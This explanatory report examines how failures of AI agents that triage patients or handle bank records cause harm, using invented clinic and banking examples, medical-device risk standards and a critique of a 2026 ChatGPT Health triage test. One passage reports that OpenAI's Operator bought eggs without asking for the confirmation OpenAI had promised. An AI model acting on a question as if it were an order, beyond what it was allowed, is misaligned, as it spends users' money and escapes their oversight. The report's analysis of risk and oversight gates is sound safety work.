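# AI agents in health triage and with financial records: what makes a failure serious, and how to gate such uses

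## From an agent's output to an action: triage and financial records

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies) to take actions through other software as well as produce answers. People now use agents for jobs such as sorting patients by how soon they need care and reading or acting on bank and investment records.

People use the word "agent" loosely. Joshi (2025), in *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers*, acknowledges this and uses it for systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user with growing autonomy. In her example, a chatbot suggests flight routes, while an agent finds the cheapest flight, books it, fills in the passport details and emails the boarding pass. *Agents of Change*, a blog post from Partnership on AI, which brings together industry, academia and civil society, makes the same distinction with restaurants.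 A chatbot that gets the dates wrong gives the customer a bad list, but an agent that makes the same mistake books a table for the wrong date.

An agent acts through tools, which are pieces of software it can operate, such as a calendar, a medical records search or a bank's payment form. The model itself only writes text. To use a tool, it writes the tool's name and the required details in a fixed format. When the surrounding program detects text in that format, it runs the tool and returns the result to the model. For example, the program sends 200 dollars to Anna if the model writes the request in the payment tool's format, but not if the model writes "Send 200 dollars to Anna" as a sentence in a reply.

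The developer is the organisation that built the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent with patients or customers, such as a hospital, clinic, bank or app company. OpenAI is both when it offers ChatGPT to the public, but the two are often separate. *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes refinancing agents that can ask a customer, during a conversation, for permission to connect a bank account. A lender that uses such an agent is its deployer, even if other companies built the agent and its underlying model.

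### Triage and its two errors

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care, before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. A simple scale for advising the public has four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

Under-triage is rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage is rating it as more urgent. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* reports examples of both from the 2026 test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which Ranji also cites in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. The chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours for emergencies including diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that is fatal without treatment. It gave the same advice to a patient with a three-day sore throat who could have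 stayed at home. The same advice can therefore be wrong in either direction, and the advice alone doesn't show which.

### One message to a clinic

Suppose a man writes in his clinic's app that he has felt short of breath since last night. The clinic uses an agent to handle messages before they enter its queue. The app sends the model his message, along with the clinic's instructions and, if the clinic allows it, parts of his medical record.

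The agent asks the man whether he is breathless at rest, whether his chest hurts and which medicines he takes. The model's only evidence is his typed replies and the record, whereas a nurse on the telephone might also hear him stop for breath mid-sentence. Anything the agent fails to ask about, or the man plays down, is missing from every later step.

The model then writes one of the four levels, such as "within 24 to 48 hours", in the format the clinic's scheduling tool expects, and the program enters it in the scheduling system. At this point the output becomes an action, because other software sorts patients by that entry. Any doubt left from the conversation is not recorded unless the clinic has made a field for it.

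In a queue sorted by urgency, a patient loses their place whenever a more urgent message arrives. Suppose twelve messages are ahead of the man's, one nurse works through six an hour, and two messages more urgent than his arrive every hour. The number ahead of him falls by four an hour, so the nurse reaches him after three hours. In a first-come queue, she would have reached him after two.

Closed hours add to the wait. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT happen outside 8am to 5pm. An even spread around the clock would give roughly the same share (63%, or 73% if weekends count as closed), so this is weak evidence of any special demand at night. Still, if messages to a clinic's own agent follow the same pattern, most will arrive when the clinic is closed.

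There are four points on this path where a person may look, and the clinic's choices settle most of them:

- The man himself may see the label and object to it, if the app displays it.
- A nurse may read the exchange before the label enters the system.
- A nurse may skim the whole list during the day, the low-urgency end included.
- A clinician finally sees the patient.

A clinic can leave out every step except the last, and the timing of that step depends on the agent's urgency rating. If the clinic leaves out the others, a lower rating means a longer wait before anyone could notice that the rating was wrong.

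### One question about money

Suppose another customer asks, "Can I put $2,000 into savings this month?" An agent able to move the money could treat her question as an order. Joshi describes a similar, smaller case. A user asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find the nearby grocery store with the cheapest eggs, and the agent reportedly bought a dozen at a total cost of $31, even though OpenAI had given assurances that Operator would ask for confirmation.

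The agent needs her records to answer at all, and one of two common ways to give it access is to share her username and password. The agent then logs in to the bank's website as she would, and the bank may struggle to tell the software from the account holder, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Because a shared password carries no limits of its own, the agent can do whatever her login allows. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* points out that her consent does not mean the bank has consented, but also cites a banking source's caution that such activity is not automatically "unauthorised" when the account holder gave the details away freely. Several large US banks were blocking outside agents by October 2026, when Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that agents were getting into customers' accounts.

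The alternative is a connection with set permissions. OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT* describes a feature that links ChatGPT to US accounts. The customer chooses to connect, signs in through Plaid (a company that links apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions), selects her institutions and returns to ChatGPT, which usually needs a few minutes to sync and categorise the data. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can then see balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, but not full account numbers. She can disconnect at any time, and OpenAI then deletes the synced data within 30 days. Financial details from her conversations stay in her chat history until she deletes that too.

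An agent can make mistakes reading the records even when no one acts maliciously and no money moves. An institution may share balances but only part of the transaction history, and OpenAI warns that the software may count transfers or credit card payments as spending. If it counts a $2,000 card payment as well as the purchases that the payment covered, the month's spending looks $2,000 higher than it was, and the answer to her question may change from yes to no.

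The agent's access rights determine whether the last step is an answer or a transfer. Read-only access lets the agent see records but not change them or move money. Transaction rights let it move money, place trades or change account settings. ChatGPT's access to linked accounts is read-only, and OpenAI says it cannot move money, pay bills, make trades or change account settings. The customer gets advice and must open her bank's own app to act on it. An agent with transaction rights can complete the transfer with one more tool call, and no one reviews the transfer after her request unless the deployer or the bank requires confirmation.

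An approved connection is not necessarily harmless, because the way an agent connects to an account does not determine what it may do there. Airwallex, a payments company, and Charles Schwab, the US broker, both use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software, but they give agents different rights. Airwallex lets finance teams operate their accounts through outside agents, as The Paypers' *Airwallex launches ChatGPT plugin for AI agent finance* describes. Schwab is preparing connections that will fetch balances and do research but never move a client's money. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* explains that this limit comes from permissions Schwab applies, since the protocol does not make a connection read-only by itself.

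### Who turns the output into an effect

Reports about "AI triage" or "AI in your bank account" often conflate three arrangements that differ in who or what comes between the agent's output and its effect.

In the most familiar arrangement, a chatbot advises a person, who may follow the advice, ignore it or call a nurse. ChatGPT with linked bank accounts still fits this arrangement, because it reads records through a tool but leaves every action to the customer. The test of ChatGPT Health fits too, because it measured the quality of advice and no patient's place in a queue depended on the result.

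When an agent's label controls a patient queue, software acts on the label, and the patient may never learn that there was one. Finance has a rough counterpart. At the Swiss bank UBS, agents send financial advisers thousands of alerts a day, for instance when a client's annuity nears maturity, according to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (2026). The alerts steer the advisers' attention, so a client whose case should have triggered an alert but didn't may be left waiting.

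An agent acts by itself when its output takes effect without anyone reviewing it first. A payment agent with transaction rights and no confirmation step is one example. Another would be a clinic's agent that closes a message with advice to stay at home and passes nothing on to a nurse. The UBS agents can execute trades and transfers, but only after an adviser approves the transaction. That approval is a gate, a condition that an output must meet before it takes effect. Without the gate, the same software would act by itself, with the same error rate.

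### How widely people use them

Of these arrangements, chatbot advice has the most public numbers, but nearly all of them are a company's counts of its own users. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT healthcare questions, and that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users did so every week. By July, OpenAI's figure was more than 300 million people a week (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). These counts cover every healthcare topic, including insurance claims, so only some of those people were asking how urgent a symptom was.

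The 40 million figure, which Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) published on 5 January, covers ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced the ChatGPT Health product, a dedicated area for health conversations and linked medical records, two days later, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) noted that it began with a waitlist. The figure therefore cannot count that product's users. Yet *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the home institution of the triage test's lead author, includes the claim that 40 million people a day were using "the tool". The product became harder to separate from the rest of ChatGPT in July, when OpenAI opened it to US adults and moved its features into ordinary chats, as eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health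 Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* reported. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) gave a different 40 million figure, which counts weekly messages from US users only about someone else's care.

The money figures need the same caution. OpenAI said in May 2026 that more than 200 million people a month asked ChatGPT financial questions, on topics such as budgets and investments. It announced this the day it first let a group of paying US users link their financial accounts, so the figure counts people who typed questions and doesn't measure how many have connected a bank. The feature has since reached free users in the US, and Google added account linking for its Gemini assistant in November. PYMNTS's *Plaid Teams With Google for AI-Powered Personal Finance* (2026) cites research by Plaid, which has a commercial interest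 in the result, that found 55% of people had used AI for a money task in the past year. Far fewer want AI to manage their money directly. In PYMNTS's own surveys from July to September, 16% were interested, down from 20% the previous autumn.

Agents that act are newer, and there is less evidence about them. A June 2026 KPMG survey, reported by InvestmentNews, found that 51% of banks were piloting AI agents, though a pilot can be very small. A Bain consultant told the same outlet that banks still use agents mainly for internal purposes, with a person involved in any critical function. In December, OpenAI widened consumer access to Dots, a personal agent that carries out tasks by itself through a computer and connected apps, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*, a Russian report that draws on Bloomberg.

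No figure has turned up for how many clinics use agents whose label sets a patient's place in the triage queue, but the technology to do this is on sale. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from November 2026, introduced agents that operate a computer and work across healthcare software, which is most of what the clinic in the illustration would need.

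## What makes a failure consequential

Two agents can make mistakes equally often and do very different amounts of harm, depending on what a mistake can affect and what happens after it. If a restaurant's agent gets one booking in twenty wrong, the restaurant gets some annoyed phone calls, but if a clinic's agent under-triages one emergency in twenty, some of those patients may die.

### Stakes, reversibility and freedom to act

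Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) sets out a framework for deciding how closely to monitor an agent. The decision depends on the stakes of the agent's actions, how reversible those actions are, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design enables it to do.

Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. Low-stakes tasks include scheduling, summarising, and writing things like CVs and websites. High-stakes ones include tasks that affect someone's health or safety and any that involve access to sensitive personal or financial data. An agent that can read bank records is therefore high-stakes even if it can't move money.

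These examples sort agents by type of task, which can mislead. Booking a restaurant table and booking a scan for suspected cancer are both scheduling, but a wrong date for the table spoils an evening, while a wrong date for the scan can delay treatment. A deployer has to ask what harm a mistake could do in its own setting.

Reversibility is how easily someone can correct a failure once the agent has acted. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, and actions in a test environment as reversible. Many real actions fall in between, so it is more useful to ask how fully someone can undo an action, and until when, than whether it is reversible. A bank may be able to recover a mistaken transfer the same day but not a week later, after the recipient has spent the money. A nurse can change a triage label from "within 24 to 48 hours" to "emergency"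 in seconds, at any time, but she can't undo the hours the patient has already waited.

An agent with few affordances follows a fixed workflow with tools chosen in advance, while an agent with many affordances chooses and combines its own tools, plans over many steps and carries memory from one session to the next. This freedom lets one mistake cause others. If an agent wrongly notes that a patient has no heart disease, and the note stays in its memory, it can assign too little urgency to his next three messages.

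Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for direct action, such as editing files, running code or making financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. These figures measure what agents are equipped to do and don't show how often they do it badly.

### Time, reach and the person affected

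The Partnership on AI framework is meant for catching failures, but its three factors do not include the chance of catching one. A comparison of two uses needs to include that chance explicitly, because an error that someone corrects in time may do no harm. Whether the correction comes in time depends on the detection delay, which is the time between the failure and when someone able to correct it learns of it. A three-hour delay hardly matters for a restaurant booking on Saturday, but for a patient having a stroke, it may use up the period in which treatment works best.

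The trading firm Knight Capital shows how expensive a short delay in stopping a faulty system can be. On 1 August 2012, it installed trading software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes how the firm lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before its staff stopped the system. At the same average rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $49 million. The software was not a language model, but an AI agent with transaction rights could also repeat a mistake faster than people can notice it.

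Sometimes detecting a failure stops it without undoing the harm. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Closing the leak prevented further exposure, but anyone who had already read the data would still know what it contained.

Harm also depends on reach, which is how many people one fault affects. A tired nurse may misjudge several patients on one shift. A bad line in an agent's instructions can affect every similar patient, at every hour, until someone changes it. The risk is larger still when many organisations use the same model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models groups of agents that share a model, prompt templates or tools, and finds that this common element creates a risk that diversification cannot remove. (The paper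 uses "reach" differently, for the most harm an agent could do if it used its access fully.)

The same failure can also hurt one person much more than another, so the amount of money lost or the length of a delay is an incomplete measure of harm. A customer with $50,000 in savings may barely notice a mistaken $400 transfer, while a customer whose rent is due tomorrow may be unable to pay it. Similarly, frail patients can tolerate less delay in care.

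### From an error rate to a number of people

A simple formula combines most of these factors:

**expected serious harms = cases × error rate × share not caught in time × share of those that end in serious harm**

Running example A is an invented clinic service whose agent handles 1,000 contacts a day, of which 30 are true emergencies. The agent under-triages 5% of the emergencies, or 1.5 a day. A later check catches 60% of those in time and misses the other 0.6 a day. Of the patients it misses, 10% come to serious harm, which is 0.06 a day, or about 22 people a year.

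All of these numbers are assumptions, including the 60%, and real reviewers may catch far fewer errors. The example still shows how easily an overall accuracy figure can hide the harm. The agent under-triages 1.5 of its 1,000 daily contacts, so the clinic could truthfully say that 99.85% of contacts avoid this error. But the dangerous form of the error can occur only in an emergency, so the formula should use the 30 emergencies rather than all 1,000 contacts.

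A booking agent that also handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 5% wrong makes 50 errors a day. That is 33 times the triage agent's number of under-triages, but a phone call fixes nearly all of them. In example A, one under-triage in 25 leads to serious harm, which adds up to 22 serious harms a year. The booking agent makes about 18,000 errors a year, so one in 830 would have to do comparable damage to match that total, which seems unlikely for restaurant bookings.

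By the same formula, halving the error rate would spare about 11 people a year. Raising the share of errors caught from 60% to 80% would spare as many, because it halves the share missed. The better investment for a clinic depends on which of these changes is cheaper and more certain to work. Removing the check would raise the yearly total from 22 to 55.

Srivastava and Sah use a similar formula, in which the expected loss per decision is the probability of failure, times the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, times the average severity of that harm. They then assume that a faulty output always causes harm once it takes effect, so the middle term becomes the probability that nobody stops the output. This assumption suits a runaway trading program better than triage, where many patients with a wrong label recover anyway. Using one probability for a failure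 not being caught and another for an uncaught failure ending in serious harm avoids the assumption.

Their Knight Capital example shows how such formulas can appear more exact than they are. They treat the firm's actual loss as an expected loss and work backwards to a 98% chance of failure, a probability that one event cannot establish. They estimate that better oversight would have cut the expected loss to $74 million and better testing to $45 million, but both estimates depend on numbers they chose for illustration. The example also does little to support their argument that organisations spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight.

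The estimate for example A is similarly sensitive to its assumptions. If the check catches 40% to 80% of errors, and 5% to 20% of the cases it misses lead to serious harm, the yearly number of serious harms could range from 5 to 66. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026), which applies a multiplied risk score to a bank agent that processes loan documents, advises readers to use its scores for comparison and not as estimates of actual losses. That advice makes sense here too, because the formula can show that a triage error is far more dangerous than a booking error but is poor at predicting whether 15 or 30 people will be harmed.

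### How medical-device regulation handles the same problem

Makers of medical devices have long separated a failure from the harm it may cause. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, explains that a manufacturer may split the probability of harm in two:

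**P = P1 × P2**

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, meaning that a person is exposed to a possible source of harm. P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. In example A, the hazardous situation is an emergency patient left waiting with an uncorrected label. P1 is 5% × 40%, or 2% of emergencies, and P2 is 10%. Their product is 0.2%, or one emergency in 500. Over 10,950 emergencies a year, that is again about 22 people harmed.

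The standard is mainly for manufacturers, but a clinic or bank can use its method. It helps to assess each route from a hazard to harm separately. A low-urgency label might lead to a night of avoidable pain, a permanent injury or a death, each with its own probability and severity. Van Vroonhoven warns against looking only at the worst outcome, because a milder harm that happens much more often can be the larger risk.

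Regulators also use a simpler tool that needs no probabilities. *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, provides a grid that categorizes software by the patient's situation and the role of the software's output. The categories range from I, the lowest impact, to IV, the highest. The US FDA reproduces the grid on its website.

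| Patient's situation | Output used to treat or diagnose | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Triage counts as driving clinical management because it guides the next test or treatment, so the agent in example A would be in category III. Its 970 daily contacts that are not emergencies don't lower the category, because software used in several kinds of situation takes the highest category that applies to any of them. If the agent only gathered information for a nurse and triggered no immediate action, it would be in category II.

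The grid also factors in who the patients and users are. A situation is critical when accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability, and IMDRF lists a fragile target population, such as children, as one sign of such a situation. IMDRF also treats a serious situation as critical when lay people use the software without professional support. A patient using a triage app alone at home may have nobody to notice a bad answer.

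The grid does not include the agent's error rate, so a triage agent that misses one emergency in ten gets the same category as one that misses one in a thousand. This makes the grid a poor way to choose between two triage agents, but a reasonable way to decide how much evidence a clinic needs before relying on either.

IMDRF's later *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the grid with degrees of autonomy. These range from software that advises a person to software that acts by itself. In between are software that people supervise and can stop, and software that acts alone only in certain cases, for example by filtering out normal results and sending abnormal ones to a clinician. In that example, the clinician never sees a dangerous case that the software has marked as normal.

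### The same error with different access to money

Running example B is an invented app with 100,000 linked bank accounts. Each month, its agent performs one million tasks, about ten per account, and gets 1,000 of them (0.1%) wrong.

When an agent can only read financial records, its mistakes are wrong answers, such as savings advice based on a double-counted card payment. A customer loses money only if the answer affects what she does, and she has a chance to notice the mistake first. Some customers will be worse off, but most individual mistakes will probably be small and easy to correct.

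If the agent instead has transaction rights and each of the 1,000 wrong tasks is a mistaken transfer of $400, the transfers total $400,000 a month. If the app company recovers 70% of the money, $120,000 a month is lost, or $1.44 million a year. Only the agent's permissions have changed, since the model and its error rate are the same as before.

An average also doesn't show how losses are distributed among customers. The $120,000 could mean that all 1,000 customers lose $120 each, or that 700 get everything back and 300 lose the full $400. If one in twenty of those 300 then misses rent or another essential payment, 15 people a month suffer serious harm. The same total loss could seriously harm many more people, or none, depending on how much customers have saved.

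If a single fault exposes the records of all 100,000 customers, it counts as only one error among 12 million tasks a year. Giving the agent read-only access instead of transaction rights greatly reduces the risk of mistaken transfers, but it does not prevent a leak, which requires only reading the records. The company also cannot reverse the exposure as a bank may reverse a transfer.

### Rare disasters

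Multiplying probability by severity can rank a risk like the leak too low. Suppose the leak has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 per customer, or $5 million in total. Its expected cost is $50,000 a year, and that of the mistaken transfers is about 29 times as high. A company that ranked its risks this way would deal with the transfers and might leave the leak for later. But if it had $2 million in reserve, it could survive an ordinary year of mistaken transfers and go bankrupt from the leak.

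The 1% yearly risk of a leak is also much harder to estimate than the 0.1% error rate. A company can measure the error rate by checking a sample of its million monthly tasks, but it can't learn much about a rare leak from its own history. The chance of three years without a leak is 97% if the yearly risk is 1% and 86% if it is 5%, so a clean record over that period is barely any help in telling the two risks apart.

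Separate averages can also hide what happens on a very bad day. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* models an adverse state in which agents use capabilities that normally lie dormant, while reviewers are overloaded and detection gets worse. This is a plausible assumption of the model, not a measured result. Suppose a faulty update in example A raises the under-triage rate from 5% to 50% for a day. If the check still caught 60% of errors, the expected number of serious harms that day would rise tenfold, from 0.06 to 0.6. If the extra work cut that catch rate to 20%, the expected number would be 1.2, twenty times the usual figure.

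One response is to require a minimum level of protection against some possible outcomes, whatever their estimated probability. Medical-device practice comes close to this. IMDRF's 2025 document suggests setting the probability of software failure to 1 and estimating risk from the other factors, because there is no broad consensus on how to estimate that probability. It also recommends assigning a risk category before taking protective measures into account, so a manufacturer can't get a lower category by promising a good safeguard.

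If the agent in example A had a failure probability of 1, it would under-triage all 30 emergencies every day. With the same later check, about 440 people a year would come to serious harm. This is the harm the clinic would be relying on the agent to prevent, not a forecast. If the restaurant's agent also failed every time, it would make 1,000 wrong bookings a day, which would be a disaster for the restaurant but would not put anyone in hospital.

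A floor needs limits, because almost any agent could contribute to a death if enough unlikely things happened in a row. ISO 14971 offers a practical limit by requiring manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable sequences of events. That clearly covers a triage agent that misses a heart attack, but not a restaurant agent whose wrong booking puts a diner on a road where he has an accident. The sensible order for a deployer is to use the floor to set the minimum protections, then use the formula to compare the options that meet it. A deployer needs both, because the formula alone can hide the leak and the floor doesn't distinguish between agents that meet it.

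### The harm from not using an agent

Refusing to use an agent can also hurt people. The 22 serious harms in example A would be a reason to withhold the agent only if patients did better without it. Suppose nurses working without the agent would under-triage 8% of the same emergencies, with the same later check. About 35 people a year would be seriously harmed, 13 more than with the agent. If the nurses would under-triage only 3%, about 13 people would be seriously harmed, nine fewer than with the agent. The clinic can't tell which case applies by testing only the agent.

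Medical-device regulation allows this comparison in principle. According to van Vroonhoven, the current edition of ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to judge all the remaining risks together against the device's benefits, because several small risks, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one. If the total is too high, the manufacturer can add protections, change the device, restrict its use (for instance by excluding vulnerable patients) or, as a last resort, abandon it. A clinic can likewise keep using an agent for repeat prescriptions but send every message about breathlessness straight to a nurse.

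In example B, the mistaken transfers cost an average of $1.20 per account each month. If the agent saves the average customer $2 a month in late fees and overdraft charges, customers as a group gain $80,000 a month. But the savings are spread over 100,000 people, while the losses may fall on 300 of them at $400 each. The company can correct much of that imbalance by repaying the 300 in full, for $120,000 a month, rather than leaving them to bear the cost of its agent's mistakes.

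## How a wrong triage decision harms a patient

In example A, 10% of the under-triaged emergencies that the later check missed ended in serious harm. The real share varies greatly by illness, depending on how much worse the patient gets while waiting and how much of that damage doctors can repair.

### When hours matter

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and brain cells keep dying until blood flow returns. Doctors can often dissolve the clot with a drug, but they generally give it only within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms. Suppose a woman notices at 8am that her arm is weak and messages her clinic, where an AI agent labels the message "within 24 to 48 hours". If a nurse corrects the label at 2pm, the woman still reaches hospital that day, but too late for the drug.

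Diabetic ketoacidosis usually leaves more time. Without enough insulin, the body burns fat for fuel and releases acids faster than it can clear them. Early on, the patient may feel only thirsty and slightly sick, and insulin and fluids will reverse the process. Without treatment, she may be unconscious a day or two later. A triage label one level too low may do her no harm if a nurse catches it within an hour or two, but she could die if nobody looks until the next day.

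A low urgency rating can also lead a patient to delay care. Azeem Majeed, a GP and professor at Imperial College London, warned in Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* that AI triage may create "a false sense of reassurance". A man who would have gone to hospital at midnight may stay in bed because an app's advice is to see a doctor within two days.

### How over-triage fills emergency departments

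Of the 1,000 daily contacts in example A, 970 are not emergencies. If the agent sends 10% of those to the emergency department, 97 people a day go there without needing to. The agent also sends the 28 or 29 emergencies it rates correctly, so more than three-quarters of the patients it sends could have gone elsewhere.

Suppose the clinic makes the agent more cautious, which halves under-triage to 2.5% but doubles over-triage to 20%. The agent now catches three more emergencies every four days and sends another 97 people to hospital every day, about 130 for each extra emergency it catches. That may be worthwhile if the emergency department has room. If it is full, the extra patients occupy nurses, beds and scanners that sicker people are waiting for. Hospitals sort patients again on arrival, which protects the sickest, but a nurse has to assess all 97 to find out that they can wait.

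An unnecessary visit also takes the patient's time and often costs them money. Someone who has gone to hospital twice unnecessarily may ignore a third warning, even if it is correct.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's product for both errors from 9 to 11 January 2026, starting two days after its announcement. They wrote two versions of each of 30 patient cases. One version included laboratory results, vital signs and examination findings, and the other gave only symptoms and history. Three doctors independently chose the correct level on the four-level scale for each of the 60 versions.

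The researchers then ran every vignette in 16 variants. These combined the patient's race (Black or white) and gender with two optional additions, a remark that played down the symptoms and an obstacle to getting care, such as having no insurance. The 60 vignettes gave 960 responses, each from a new conversation. The researchers instructed ChatGPT Health in the prompt to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first.

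Half of the vignettes had a single correct level. In the other half, either of two neighbouring levels was acceptable. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance* gives these results for the half with a single correct level:

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
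| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% under-triage rate in the bottom row, which made the headlines, covers only the responses about emergencies. Some coverage overstated it, including a Pulse article that said ChatGPT had under-triaged more than half of the cases. Across all 480 responses in the table, ChatGPT under-triaged in only 43, or 9%. Over-triage was much more common, at 119 responses, or 25%.

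When ChatGPT Health had only symptoms and history, it rated 95% of the mild, stay-at-home cases too high. Adding test results to the message reduced this to 34%. Test results did not improve its ratings of emergencies, 47% of which it rated too low without them and 56% with them.

### What the 52% rests on

The 64 emergency responses came from only two patients. One was a 36-year-old with asthma who had wheezed for 12 hours and used an inhaler four times with partial relief. The other was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes in early ketoacidosis. During the journal's review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies and counted them separately.

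| Emergency | Rated too low, with measurements | Rated too low, without |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma therefore accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. Pooling all six emergencies would have given an error rate of 33 in 192, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the product misses real emergencies, because the researchers chose the cases and people don't fall ill in those proportions.

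The 16 variants also add less information than you might expect from their number. A reviewer pointed out in the peer review file for Ramaswamy's paper that if the variations barely change the answer, the researchers have not really stress-tested the model 960 times. Asking about the same asthma patient 32 times shows that the answer is stable, but it shows little about how the product handles other people with asthma.

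Still, the answer was worrying. In the version with measurements, the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly above normal. Fast breathing usually lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level during an asthma attack can mean that the breathing muscles are tiring. In its explanations, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and described the attack as needing prompt attention, but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Mount Sinai quotes Ramaswamy as saying that the system identified early signs of respiratory failure in one asthma scenario and still advised waiting.

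### Played-down symptoms and crisis notices

A remark that played down the symptoms most clearly affected cases where two triage levels were acceptable. The recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with the remark (13%) and in 8 of 240 without it (3%). Most answers were still acceptable, so the shift was often from one defensible level to another. The researchers found no significant effect in the clearly urgent cases, where under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (15 of 112) than without it (20 of 112).

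The test showed no significant effect of race or gender either, but it was too small to rule one out. For the clearly urgent cases, the odds of under-triage for Black patients could have been anywhere from half to more than seven times those for white patients.

The team also found that, across seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health displayed a notice directing people to a suicide-crisis line in 41 of 224 responses. For one patient who had identified a suicide method, the notice appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal medical measurements such as laboratory values. Two other patients who had identified a method never received the notice.

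A person in crisis could not rely on seeing the notice, which appeared in 17% of responses about the highest-risk patients, 24% in the middle group and 6% in the lowest. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, described the notices as inverted relative to risk, but the counts are too uneven to establish that. All of the middle group's notices came from one scenario, which the supplement labels both "passive" and "active". The lowest-risk group had the most notices if that scenario belongs with the passive ones, and the fewest if it doesn't.

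### The same cases in other formats

According to Pulse, OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued during peer review that the true error rate is probably higher than the test found, because tidy vignettes are easier than the incomplete messages people really send. But real users can answer follow-up questions, which the prompt did not allow.

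In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the 60 original vignettes, without the added remarks and obstacles. They used the original prompt, the same prompt without its answer instructions, and a rewrite in a patient's own style. They tested the rewrite both with and without requiring the model to answer with a letter. For the free-text answers, two other language models decided which of the four triage levels the advice matched.

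| Wording and answer | Four emergency vignettes rated too low | All 60 vignettes rated acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one letter | 17% | 82% |
| Original wording, free text | 35% | 81% |
| Patient's style, free text | 50% | 79% |
| Patient's style, one letter | 21% | 84% |

Overall accuracy changed by only a few points, but under-triage of the emergencies tripled between the lowest and the highest row. In the patient-style free-text answers, every emergency counted as under-triaged had advice matched to "within 24 to 48 hours". For the two vignettes without measurements, the models had told the patient to get seen that same day. The scale has no level for "today", so that advice had to count either as an emergency or as something that could wait until tomorrow.

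This gives OpenAI's case only limited support. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. Each format also produced a new answer, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. They had earlier claimed that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but withdrew that as a general claim after the fuller test showed slightly worse results for patient-style free text.

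They point out that their 17% should be compared with one in four, because ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in the plain version they used. That vignette was the asthma patient with measurements. The six other models sent this patient to the emergency department in all 12 runs of the same prompt, while ChatGPT Health recommended waiting in 13 of its 16 variants. Requiring a letter as the answer can't explain that difference, so the error probably came from ChatGPT Health or the model behind it. According to the study log, the model was a version of GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

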